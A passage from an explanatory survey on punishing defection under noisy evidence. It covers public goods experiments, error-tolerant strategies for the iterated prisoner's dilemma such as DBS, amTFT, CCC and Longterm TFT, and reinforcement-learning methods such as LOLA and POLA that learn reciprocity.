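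In Section 3's calculation, penalties should be heavier when the evidence is weaker. These players instead punished more lightly and more often, which produced more misfires without much more deterrence. At 50% accuracy, they earned an average of 31.2 tokens per period, compared with 35.3 in groups that could not punish. They would have earned 30 if nobody had contributed or punished.

Grechenig and colleagues measured how players changed their contributions after being punished. Players who had contributed less than the group average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens for each token others spent on punishing them. Players who had contributed at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5 tokens for each token. Signal accuracy made no significant difference to either response, although players in the noisy treatments could have blamed a false signal for their punishment. Grechenig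 and colleagues do not report what share of penalties fell on cooperators.

### Penalties under a shared record

Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to raise net earnings, since groups need time to discipline free-riders and can then stop punishing them. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, therefore ran the game for 50 rounds, with 339 participants in groups of three. Each player contributed all or none of their 20 tokens, and each contribution gave every group member 10 tokens. In the noisy treatments, all group members saw the same record, which showed 10% of contributions as "no contribution" but always recorded free-riding correctly. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target in the regular version and 6 in the strong version.

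| | Average contribution | Tokens spent punishing each player, per round | Net earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate record** | | | |
| No punishment | 5.59 | – | 22.80 |
| Regular | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 |
| Strong | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 |
| **10% of contributions misrecorded** | | | |
| No punishment | 4.04 | – | 22.02 |
| Regular | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 |
| Strong | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 |

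When the record was accurate, harsher punishment led to higher earnings. When it contained errors, regular punishment lowered earnings, and strong punishment brought them back to roughly the level without punishment. In that case, regular penalties raised contributions enough to add about 2.8 tokens to each player's earnings per round, but the penalties and the cost of imposing them took away about 5.7. Strong penalties added 6.0 tokens and took away 4.5. The loss under regular punishment is significant in a regression but not in a direct comparison of group averages (p = 0.319). Ambrus and Greiner also found no significant difference in earnings between strong punishment and none.

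Their averages also fit Section 3's point that better deterrence raises the share of sanctions that misfire. Under regular punishment, players contributed 48% of the time, and about 8% of the "no contribution" records were false. Under strong punishment, they contributed 80% of the time, and 29% of those records were false. If punishers treated all such records alike, as they had to when they could not tell them apart, about 7% of the tokens spent on regular punishment and about 20% of those spent on strong punishment went towards punishing contributors with false records. Punishers also penalised some contributors with correct records, perhaps for earlier offences or out of spite.

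Contributors who received penalties were less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was about two-thirds smaller if the record of their contribution was wrong. Players who can see the false record know why the others punished them, which seems to make the penalty easier to accept. In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment, the signals were private, so punished players had no such explanation.

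*Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports a later experiment in which players decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. Voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether or not the records of contributions contained errors. Although a vote cannot correct a false record that every voter sees, it can stop one member from punishing a contributor out of spite. A comparison with groups in which one member decided on punishment suggests that this is the main reason voting helped.

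These experiments used small sums, and the participants were mostly students. In Grechenig and colleagues' sessions, a typical penalty took about 15 euro cents from its target. If someone could lose a job or a supplier because of a mistaken punishment, punishers might be more careful and their targets angrier, but the experiments don't show which effect would be larger. Participants also knew the exact error rate, which people rarely do outside a laboratory.

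### When the target can punish back

Neither of the two noisy penalty experiments could produce a feud, because both hid the punishers' identities. A player who received an undeserved penalty could contribute less or punish somebody at random, but could not reliably retaliate against the person responsible. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. Nikiforakis's 2004 working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reports that cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and among strangers, and that participants wasted money in "costly confrontations".

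That experiment allowed a single round of counter-punishment. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011), participants' own actions determined how many rounds of punishment followed, with few restrictions on who could punish whom and when. Participants recognized the danger of feuds and chose strategies that prevented them. Retaliation therefore does more harm than the length of actual feuds suggests, because people also leave some free-riding unpunished to avoid a feud.

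These experiments vary the opportunity to retaliate, not the accuracy of the evidence, so they do not show how people respond to a penalty caused by a false signal. The experiments with noisy signals suggest that misfires would make matters worse, since contributors already cut their contributions after an undeserved penalty, and some would presumably retaliate if they could. Fear of retaliation might also prevent some misfires, because a player unsure of its evidence has one more reason not to punish, but it would discourage justified sanctions too. In a later working paper, Engelmann and Nikiforakis point to evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when individuals can choose from a wide range of punishing strategies.

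Andrighetto and colleagues ran a similar public goods game in which participants kept the same identifiers throughout. Compared with earlier results from games without counter-punishment, they found no sign that the chance to punish back lowered cooperation. Contributions and earnings were higher when participants could communicate, whether or not targets could retaliate.

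## Can an agent tell an accident from a deliberate defection?

A single defection is weak evidence of intent. Section 3 showed that where deliberate defection is rare, most observed defections are errors. A run of defections is much stronger evidence, because independent errors seldom follow one another. Suppose a partner has cooperated steadily, slips with probability ε, and in any round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to constant defection. If the observing agent keeps cooperating, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the partner has switched:

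| Defections in a row | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 45% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 88% |

If the partner really has switched to defecting, the agent loses 1 point for each extra round it waits, since it gets 0 instead of 1. It can lose far more by retaliating against an accident, because that may start one of the long exchanges described in Section 2.

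Waiting for a run of defections does not help against a partner who spaces them out, as Section 4 showed for tit-for-two-tats. That partner leaves the same record as an honest one that slips more often. Researchers have built detectors that instead use the partner's habits, the partner's gains, or the agent's own rewards. Each can wrongly flag an honest partner as a defector, and each lets a patient defector gain something.

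### Checking moves against a partner's habits

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe a program called the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which learns how its partner usually behaves and treats departures from that pattern as errors until they persist. It works as follows:

1. Assume at the start that the partner plays tit-for-tat. Keep a separate record of how the partner responds to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.
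2. When the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, record a firm rule, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation".
3. If the partner breaks a firm rule, keep the rule but start counting. If the partner follows the rule the next time it applies, reset the count to zero.
4. If the count passes a threshold, conclude that the partner has changed. Start learning new rules, and use the old ones only until the partner's behaviour contradicts them.
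5. In every round, choose the move with the best expected total over the next 60 rounds, on the assumption that the partner will go on behaving as the model predicts.

The most successful version used a threshold of four, so it revised a rule only after five violations in a row. At ε = 10%, the probability of five independent errors in a row is 1 in 100,000.

Au and Nau also considered a simpler method, a running average of how often the partner cooperates, with more weight on recent rounds. With the weights they used, one unexpected defection after a long run of mutual cooperation lowers the estimated chance of cooperation from 100% to 75%. Two or three errors close together could lower it enough to change the program's own move. In a 200-round match at ε = 10%, the chance of at least one pair of consecutive errors is 84%.

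Au and Nau tested DBS in a 2005 competition with 165 programs, matches of 200 rounds and an error rate of 10%. The best version averaged 408.0 points a match and came third. The two programs ahead of it scored 433.8 and 414.1, and each belonged to a team of 20 entries from one participant. The other 19 programs in each team recognized their leader by its opening moves and then let it exploit them. Seven of the nine versions of DBS finished in the top ten, so the result did not depend on one choice of settings. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th with 388.4 and tit-for-tat 33rd with 388.2. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned using running averages and had no noise detection. It finished around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two.

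DBS did well because it forgave errors but not deliberate defection. Against the 105 programs outside the teams, it reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, almost the same as tit-for-two-tats (55%) and far more than tit-for-tat (33%). Its partners exploited it in 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two.

DBS depends on partners having definite habits. If a partner chooses at random, DBS has no firm rules to check the partner's moves against. The competition also included only errors in carrying out moves, so the result doesn't show how DBS copes with perception errors.

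DBS is also vulnerable to what Au and Nau call a "hypocrite", which plays like tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation, because DBS cannot distinguish these defections from noise. Its published rules appear to let a hypocrite defect every third round indefinitely. After each defection the hypocrite cooperates twice, and the second time it is responding to mutual cooperation, which resets the count. In a match without errors, the hypocrite would earn 5, 3 and 3 in turn, averaging 3.67, while DBS would average 2.

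DBS stayed competitive for a long time. Hutter reports that it came first among 176 strategies in a 2017 tournament run by Marc Harper and colleagues with a 5% error rate, ahead of several strategies trained for noisy tournaments. In Hutter's own 2023 comparison, against 239 strategies, DBS was the strongest earlier strategy at every error rate he tested from 1% to 10%. His new strategy, which starts with a forgiving rule and later adapts to its partner, did better at all of them.

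Hutter also points out that DBS does not reliably cooperate with a copy of itself, a weakness that tournaments hide. Each copy learns that the other forgives defections, so its most profitable response is to defect. Each then learns that the other defects, and the best response is to keep defecting. Au and Nau, however, report that most of their versions cooperated with each other in 2005. Match length may explain part of the difference, since Hutter's games between copies ran for 1,000 rounds. Hutter solved the problem in his own strategy by having it return to the forgiving rule whenever adapting had earned it significantly less.

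His forgiving rule, Longterm TFT, judges the partner on the whole match instead of on consecutive violations. Let *N* be the number of times the agent has cooperated and *M* the number of times its partner responded with a defection. An honest partner would do this about ε*N* times, so the agent calculates how far the record departs from that:

*z* = (*M* − ε*N*) / max{1, √(ε(1−ε)*N*)}

Once it has cooperated five times, the agent always cooperates while *z* is below 2, and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. At ε = 10%, it expects 10 defections after cooperating 100 times and tolerates up to 15. After 10,000 times, it expects 1,000 and tolerates up to 1,059. A partner that slips at the expected rate could add 5 deliberate defections to the first 100 rounds, but only 59 to the first 10,000, or about 0.6% of rounds. The number of deliberate defections the agent tolerates grows with the square root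 of the length of the match, so their share shrinks towards zero. At any given point, about 2% of partners that defect only by accident will be over the limit by chance, and the agent then plays tit-for-tat with them until their record improves.

*z* measures how unusual the partner's whole record is, but not how likely it is that any particular defection was deliberate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) addresses this with an agent that treats its partner's intention as hidden and updates its belief about it from the partner's noisy actions. Inferring intentions helps the agent against partners who reciprocate, but makes it do worse against partners it could have exploited. When both agents infer each other's intentions and the error rate is high, their mistakes become correlated and cooperation fails. As with DBS, a method that works well against simple partners can fail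 when both agents use it.

### Measuring what a partner gained

All of these methods assume that every move is either a C or a D, but in most tasks agents take many small actions that nobody has labelled. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018; first released in 2017) instead defines defection by its results. Its agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), adapts tit-for-tat to *Markov games*, in which the players' actions change the situation they face next.

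One of their games, Coins, is played on a five-by-five grid where coins appear in each player's colour. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players do best overall if each collects only its own colour. The other game is a version of the Atari game Pong in which scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from its opponent, so the players do best overall if nobody scores.

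The agent works as follows:

1. Before any match, learn two policies by playing against a copy of itself. The cooperative policy comes from rewarding each copy with the sum of both players' points, and the selfish policy from rewarding each with its own points alone.
2. At each step, compare the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in its place. If they differ, simulate one batch of games that starts with the partner's actual action and another that starts with the recommended one, with both players cooperating from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its *debit* for that step.
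3. Add the debits to a running total *W*, and cooperate as long as *W* is no more than a threshold *T*.
4. When *W* passes *T*, simulate further games to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times *W*, where α is greater than 1. Play selfishly for that many steps, set *W* back to zero, and return to cooperation.

As a formula, the debit is

*D* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a**),

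where *Q* is the reward the partner can expect from situation *s* if both players cooperate after its action, *a* is the action it took, and *a** is the recommended one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection against a cooperator has a debit of 5 − 3 = 2. With *T* = 3 and α = 1.2, an agent ignores one defection. The second raises *W* to 4, so the punishment must reduce the partner's payoff by more than 4.8 points, which takes three rounds of mutual defection at 2 points each. A constant defector would get 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 in a repeating cycle, averaging 2.6 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

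A higher *T* makes the agent less likely to punish a partner wrongly because of errors in its own estimates, but it also allows more cheating. A higher α makes cheating less attractive but false alarms more damaging.

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with agents that always used one of the two policies and with a version of grim trigger. Their grim-trigger agent used the cooperative policy until its partner took any action that this policy would not have chosen, and then played selfishly for the rest of the match. The table gives each agent's average score with a copy of itself, and how much better its partner scored by cooperating than by defecting:

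| Agent | Coins: score with a copy | Coins: partner's gain from cooperating | Pong: score with a copy | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −41 | −1 | −14 |
| amTFT | 63 | 33 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | −59 | −7 | −18 |
| Always defects | 2 | −58 | −7 | −19 |

Only amTFT gave its partner a reason to cooperate. In a further test on Coins, a selfish agent trained against a fixed amTFT agent learned to cooperate, while one trained against a pure cooperator learned to exploit it.

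Grim trigger did no better than constant defection, although neither copy was deliberately defecting. There are many ways to cooperate in Coins. If an agent's coin is diagonal to it, the agent can go up and then right, or right and then up, and neither route hurts the other player. Two learned cooperative policies will sometimes differ in such choices, and grim trigger treated every difference as a defection. This is the case described in Section 1, where a cooperative partner looks different. When a partner takes an equally good route, amTFT calculates a debit of about zero and keeps cooperating.

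The comparison does not completely isolate that cause, because grim trigger also punished forever, while amTFT's punishments ended. However, an agent that briefly punished every unexpected action would still have punished its partner throughout the match.

Judging a partner by gains prevents false alarms when the partner takes an unexpected route, but not when it follows a different standard of fairness. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperation as maximizing the sum of both players' rewards, and note that other situations may call for a different standard. In one game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), an amTFT agent classifies some of its partner's actions as defections and punishes them, although the partner is following an impartial standard of its own.

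Another weakness comes from what the tally leaves out. An amTFT agent does not record whether its partner's selfish play is a punishment, so if both players use amTFT, each can count the other's punishment as a new offence. Continuing the example with *T* = 3 and α = 1.2, suppose A has slipped twice and B has just passed its threshold:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Payoffs | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
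| 1 | C | D | 0, 5 | B begins its punishment, and A records a debit of 2 |
| 2 | C | D | 0, 5 | A's tally reaches 4 |
| 3 | D | D | 1, 1 | A begins its own punishment, and B finishes |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | B records a debit of 2 |
| 5 | D | C | 5, 0 | B's tally reaches 4 |

Round 6 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats until another error breaks it. Each player averages 2.2 points a round, less than the 2.5 that tit-for-tat players get by taking turns defecting. Two amTFT agents still scored 63 on Coins, compared with 68 for pure cooperators, so such exchanges were evidently rare or short there.

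*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) adapts the tally in a way that should prevent this. Its agents, called Reciprocators, add up how much the partner has affected their own expected reward and subtract how much they have affected the partner's. If A lowers B's expected reward by 3 points and B then lowers A's by 3, both balances return to zero and neither has a reason to continue. This works only if the two agents measure harm in the same way. If each overestimated the harm it received, as in Section 2's example of growing retaliation, neither would consider the harm repaid.

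Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent also needs its two policies before the match starts. The agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) instead learn to reciprocate while they play. They led selfish learners to behave better towards the group in a two-player game and in five-player games.

### Judging by one's own rewards

To calculate a debit, an agent must see what its partner does. In Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, the agent looks only at its own rewards, as the firms in Green and Porter's cartel looked only at the price. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above

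*T* = (1 − α)·*r*(CC) + α·*r*(CD),

where *r*(CC) is the long-run average reward when both players cooperate and *r*(CD) is what the agent would average if it cooperated with a defector. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is, and has nothing to do with amTFT's α. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85 points a round.

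Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that this works in the long run if average rewards settle to a steady rate wherever the game starts. An agent whose partner always cooperates ends up cooperating too. A partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection.

Long-run averages are of little use in a short match, where bad luck can produce a low score even with a cooperative partner. In the working version, the agent therefore simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector, updating them at every step of the real match. It replaces *r*(CC) with a low percentile, *q*, of the cooperators' total scores so far. If *q* is 10%, the agent compares itself with a cooperator that has scored lower than nine out of ten. Lowering *q* or raising α reduces false alarms, but the agent then takes longer to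 notice a defector.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method, which they call consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), in a game called Fishery. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish appear on one side when young and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the agents do best if each leaves the young fish for the other. If an agent catches few mature fish, its partner may be taking the young ones, or fewer fish may have appeared. With *q* = 10% and α = 0.05, a cooperator's payoff stayed above the threshold in most simulated games with another cooperator and soon fell below it in most games with a defector. In matches of 1,000 steps, CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and defectors could not exploit them for long.

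A CCC agent that defects because of bad luck often returns to cooperating on its own. If it defects for one round while its partner is still cooperating, it earns 5 points instead of 3, which may be enough to lift it back above the threshold. But the partner loses 3 points in that round. If this drops the partner below its own threshold, both defect and earn 1 point a round while the threshold stays at 2.85, and neither can get back above it unless one of them cooperates despite being below it.

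CCC is also cheaper to run than amTFT, which has to simulate the consequences of individual actions. In the Pong game it did just as well, but Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a risky version. When a player scores in this version, its opponent loses nothing 90% of the time and 20 points the other 10%, so the average loss is still 2. The results are for matches of a fixed length, 1,000 steps in the risky version:

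| Agent | Pong: score with a copy | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating | Risky Pong: score with a copy | Risky Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −12.8 |
| CCC | 0 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | 2.6 | −3.6 | 2.5 |
| Always defects | −5.9 | −18.4 | −5.8 | −22.6 |

In the risky version, a partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting against CCC than by cooperating with it. A defector could score ten times and still have a 35% chance of having done no harm, so a CCC agent could stay above its threshold for much of the match. amTFT instead counts the expected harm against its partner as soon as the partner acts, and cooperating with it remained the better choice.

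However, two copies of amTFT scored −3.6, losing more than half of what pure cooperators gain over defectors. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that estimating debits by simulation takes many more games when losses are rare and large. Errors in these estimates may have led the agents to punish each other without cause.

People also seem to judge by results more than they should. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice. One die usually gives an even split and the other usually gives an unfair one. People's responses depended heavily on how the die fell, even though only the choice of die showed the person's intention. A CCC agent would make the same mistake and punish a partner who chose the fairer die but was unlucky.

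### How much a patient defector can take

Each detector punishes only after a certain amount of evidence, so a defector who knows the rule can stay just below that amount. The table shows what this defector could gain in a prisoner's dilemma without errors, where steady cooperation earns 3 points a round.

| Detector | Evidence needed before punishing | What a patient defector can take | Honest partners at risk |
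|---|---|---|---|
| DBS (threshold of four) | Five violations of one rule, with no compliance in between | 3.67 points a round, by defecting every third round | Those hit by a long run of errors |
| amTFT | Total gains above *T* | At most *T* points in the whole match | Those whose errors add up, or who have another standard of fairness |
| CCC (α = 0.05) | Average reward below 2.85 | About 3.1 points a round, by defecting in just under 5% of rounds | Those whose partner has been unlucky |

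The differences come mainly from when each detector resets its count. DBS resets as soon as the partner follows the rule again, so a partner that spaces out its defections never reaches the limit. amTFT resets only after a punishment, so a defector can't gain more than *T* points without being punished, however widely it spaces its defections. But accidental defections also stay in the count. With *T* = 3, every second accident leads to punishment, which happens about once in 200 rounds at ε = 1%. An agent could avoid this by subtracting the expected number of errors from the count, and Longterm TFT does something similar when it compares the number of defections with ε*N*.

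CCC averages over the whole history of play, so a long record of cooperation offsets later defections. In the simple version of the rule, a partner that has cooperated for 100 rounds can then defect 6 times in a row before CCC responds. After 1,000 rounds of cooperation, it can defect 53 times. A defector who plans to cheat once on a large scale would do best to cooperate for a long time first.

Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a pure defector can also exploit amTFT every time it returns to cooperation, and so infinitely often in an endless match. They suggest raising α with each punishment. This would make the exploited rounds steadily rarer against a constant defector, but if an honest partner slips at a constant rate, each false alarm would do more damage than the last, as in gradual tit-for-tat.

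### What an accused agent can do

Au and Nau begin with a story from the First World War that Axelrod also quotes. British and German infantry were keeping an informal truce when a salvo landed near the British trenches. After both sides had taken cover, a German climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. The British had reason to believe him because the German infantry had kept the truce until then. A listener needs a record of past behaviour to judge whether such an explanation is true. Au and Nau doubt that any communication protocol could guarantee that agents who cannot completely trust each other will identify which actions were errors.

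An agent can also apologize by cooperating while its partner punishes it, as contrite tit-for-tat does. The agent loses points by doing this, so its partner doesn't have to believe that the defection was an accident. If the agent loses more by apologizing than it gained by defecting, as it does against tit-for-tat in a long enough match, it makes no difference whether the defection was deliberate.

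A partner can apologize to a CCC agent by cooperating while the agent defects, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". The agent responds directly, because each extra point raises its average. After the partner has cooperated for 100 rounds and then defected 6 times, the agent has 300 points and needs 302.1 to cooperate, so it defects. If the partner cooperates in the next round, the agent earns 5 and has 305 points, just over the 304.95 it now needs, and it returns to cooperation. If the partner instead defects for 10 more rounds before apologizing, the partner has to cooperate for 10 rounds at 0 points each. The early apology takes only one round, but it doesn't undo the partner's gain, because the partner made 12 extra points by defecting and gave up only 3 to apologize. Over a long match, a defector's gains are limited by the threshold rather than by the points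 given up in a single apology.

Other detectors respond differently to extra cooperation. An amTFT agent sets the length of a punishment at the start and ignores what the partner does during it, so an apology then has no effect. An earlier apology could help, because the debit falls whenever the partner gives up some of its own reward. In Coins, a partner could reduce its debit by leaving one of its own coins on the board, even though this benefits nobody, because amTFT measures the partner's gain, not the amTFT agent's loss.

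DBS retaliates until its model of the partner makes cooperation look worthwhile again. The partner can bring this about by cooperating while DBS defects, which Au and Nau call showing remorse. Too much remorse could backfire, because if the partner keeps cooperating whatever DBS does, the model will predict that it always cooperates, and the most profitable response is then to defect. To restore cooperation, the partner also has to show that it will retaliate.

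An agent can apologize only for an error it knows about. In the 2005 competition, programs were not told when noise had reversed their own moves, so Au and Nau considered contrition less useful there. The same problem arises with perception errors, where the punished agent has no defection on its own record. It can still treat an unexpected punishment as a sign that something went wrong and cooperate once more, which avoids the long exchange of defections that retaliating against a tit-for-tat partner would start. But if it did this after every defection, it would be an unconditional cooperator, so it needs a way to judge which partners deserve it.

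## What do reinforcement learners do when punishment meets error?

The detectors in the previous section follow procedures that their designers wrote, but reinforcement learners have to discover for themselves that punishing is useful. Plain learners, which treat their partner as a fixed part of the environment, usually don't. When two of them start out choosing almost at random in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both end up defecting in every round. A partner that acts at random does not respond to the learner's moves, so each learner finds that defecting increases its immediate reward without reducing later rewards.

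### Learning to change a partner's behaviour

*Opponent shaping* is a family of methods that give a learner a reason to reciprocate. The best-known is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A plain learner improves its score against the partner's current policy. A LOLA agent improves its score against the policy that the partner will have after its next learning step. In symbols, it maximizes

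*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η*·∇*V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the players' expected scores, ∇ is the gradient with respect to *θ*₂, and *η* is the partner's learning rate. The partner's learning step depends on *θ*₁, so the agent can choose a policy that teaches its partner to cooperate.

In the main version of the game in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a player that cooperates loses 1/3 of a point and gives its partner 2/3. An agent's reciprocity, *ρ*, is how much more likely it is to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. The partner loses 1/3 by cooperating now and can expect to gain *ρ* × 2/3 in the next round. If another round follows with probability 0.96, cooperating is worthwhile when *ρ* is above 0.52. Two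 agents that start at random have a reciprocity of about zero, so plain learners drift into defection. A LOLA agent has a reason to raise its own reciprocity, because its partner then learns to cooperate, and the agent gains 2/3 of a point each time the partner cooperates.

When the policy is a table with one probability of cooperating for each outcome of the last round, LOLA learns exact tit-for-tat. It cooperates with probability 1.00 if its partner just cooperated and 0.00 if its partner just defected.

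This result is fragile because LOLA updates two neural networks with different weights differently, even if they behave identically. With network policies, LOLA agents cooperated on average only 41% of the time after mutual cooperation. Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the table in different coordinates, which doesn't change the behaviours it can represent. LOLA then learned to defect almost everywhere, except that after cooperating with a partner that defected, it cooperated again with probability 0.96. Two agents with this policy defect together until one cooperates by mistake. That agent then keeps cooperating for about 25 rounds on average while its partner exploits it, which is the reverse of a retaliation spiral.

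POLA, the proximal version of LOLA, limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour, whereas LOLA in effect limits how much it can change the agent's parameters. Policies that behave alike therefore receive nearly the same update, however they are parameterised. POLA agents learned to reciprocate with tabular policies, with neural networks, and with networks that have memory of the whole match. They also learned to reciprocate on a small version of Coins, where LOLA agents learned to defect.

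Later methods try to shape partners with less information about them. According to *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, LOLA's results depend on full access to the partner's policy or gradients. M-FOS (2022) avoids this requirement by learning across many training runs, each against a partner reset to its starting point. LOQA (2024) assumes only that the partner estimates the value of each action and tends to choose those it values more. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque and colleagues, 2025) reduces partner shaping to a rule close to tit-for-tat, which makes actions that help the partner more likely when the interaction so far has gone well for the agent.

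### What errors do to the learned rules

Zhao and colleagues add no slips or misreadings to the experiments in their main text. But they publish the average probabilities that their agents learned, so we can use the Markov chain from Section 2 to calculate what would happen if the agents' moves were sometimes reversed. The last two columns give the long-run share of cooperative moves when an agent meets a copy of itself. These figures are our calculations, not results from the paper.

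| Learned policy | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected | Cooperation at ε = 1% | Cooperation at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| POLA, table | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 88% | 69% |
| POLA, neural network | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 83% | 74% |
| POLA, table in other coordinates | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 97% | 85% |
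| POLA, table, with a learned model of the partner | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 70% | 56% |

LOLA learns tit-for-tat so exactly that it has the same problem with errors. POLA's policy tables are only slightly more forgiving, but that shortens retaliation considerably. An agent that cooperates 8% of the time after being exploited ends a run of alternating defections after about a dozen rounds, compared with about 50 for tit-for-tat at ε = 1%. The fourth policy is close to the generous tit-for-tat of Section 4, which would cooperate 97% and 88% of the time at these error rates. If the errors affect observations instead of actions, the figures for ε = 1% change by at most three percentage points.

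These figures are probably optimistic for many individual pairs, because each probability is an average over 20 training runs and both agents. If the 8% came from a few agents that always forgave and many that never did, most pairs would do no better than tit-for-tat players. Rounding also matters, because a probability printed as 1.00 could be as low as 0.995, which is equivalent to raising the slip rate by half a percentage point.

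The training did not reward the forgiveness shown in the table, because two agents that cooperate without errors never learn how much reward they lose through their response to a defection. A pair counted as having found tit-for-tat if it earned more than 80% of the best possible reward and both players cooperated with probability below 0.65 after a defection. Zhao and colleagues call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. With their payoffs, Section 4's formula puts the safe limit for generosity at 0.5, so an agent could meet the criterion and still be generous enough for an opponent to profit by exploiting it.

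Training with errors would give agents a reason to learn to forgive, but only a weak one if matches are short. In their tests with longer memory, Zhao and colleagues trained agents in matches of 50 rounds. At ε = 1%, two tit-for-tat players would cooperate in 81% of moves over 50 rounds, so the learner would lose much less by failing to forgive than the long-run cooperation rate of 50% suggests.

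### Reciprocity as a reward

Other methods give an agent extra reward for reciprocating, on top of the points it earns in the game. The Reciprocators of Section 6 keep a running balance of help and harm, and they earn extra reward for helping a partner while the balance is positive and for harming the partner while it is negative.

How reinforcement learners measure harm affects how they respond to accidents. A Reciprocator compares the reward it expects after its partner's action with the reward it would expect on average, given how that partner usually behaves. If we count only the current round of a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a Reciprocator that cooperates earns 3 points if its partner cooperates and 0 if its partner defects.

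| Partner | Reciprocator's usual expectation | A cooperative move counts as | A defection counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates 99% of the time | 2.97 | +0.03 | −2.97 |
| Cooperates 10% of the time | 0.30 | +2.70 | −0.30 |

An accident by the reliable partner counts almost ten times as much as a defection by the habitual defector, but over a long match both partners' totals come to zero. In 100 rounds, the reliable partner's 99 cooperative moves add 2.97 and its one slip subtracts 2.97. The method therefore adjusts for a steady error rate without needing that rate as an input, as Section 6 suggested for amTFT, but it adjusts for steady defection in the same way.

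A similar pattern appeared when the Reciprocator played a plain learner, and its cooperation rose and fell in cycles. As the learner's behaviour became predictable, its measured influence shrank towards zero and the extra reward faded. The Reciprocator then played for ordinary points and exploited the learner, which turned the extra reward negative and pushed the Reciprocator back to cooperating. To keep a partner from manipulating the baseline, the method updates it only periodically, using records from many earlier matches. The main experiments did not include reversed moves or corrupted observations.

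Eccles and colleagues gave each agent a "niceness" score and reduced its reward in proportion to the square of the gap between its score and its partner's. In Coins, one version of this score subtracts 1 each time a player takes a coin of the other's colour, and each offence counts for less as time passes. They treat this fading memory as the source of forgiveness, and an agent that remembers for longer is slower to forgive.

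Matching a total has a different effect from copying the last move. If two agents that match totals met and A took one of B's coins by accident, B would take one of A's coins in return. A would not retaliate, because its record would include its own offence, and the scores would be almost equal, so neither would have a reason to continue. If A instead misread a move by B as an offence, their records would differ, as they do for contrite tit-for-tat. A would take a coin to match an offence that never happened, B would take one back, and A would see that as a new offence.

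In Eccles and colleagues' experiments, one selfish learner played with a single reciprocating agent in Coins and with several in the five-player games. Each reciprocating agent matched the selfish learner's score, not another reciprocator's. The selfish learners became more cooperative, but returned to free-riding when they continued training without the reciprocators. So if an agent stops punishing because its evidence is unreliable, its partners will probably relearn defection.

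### Training with errors and without

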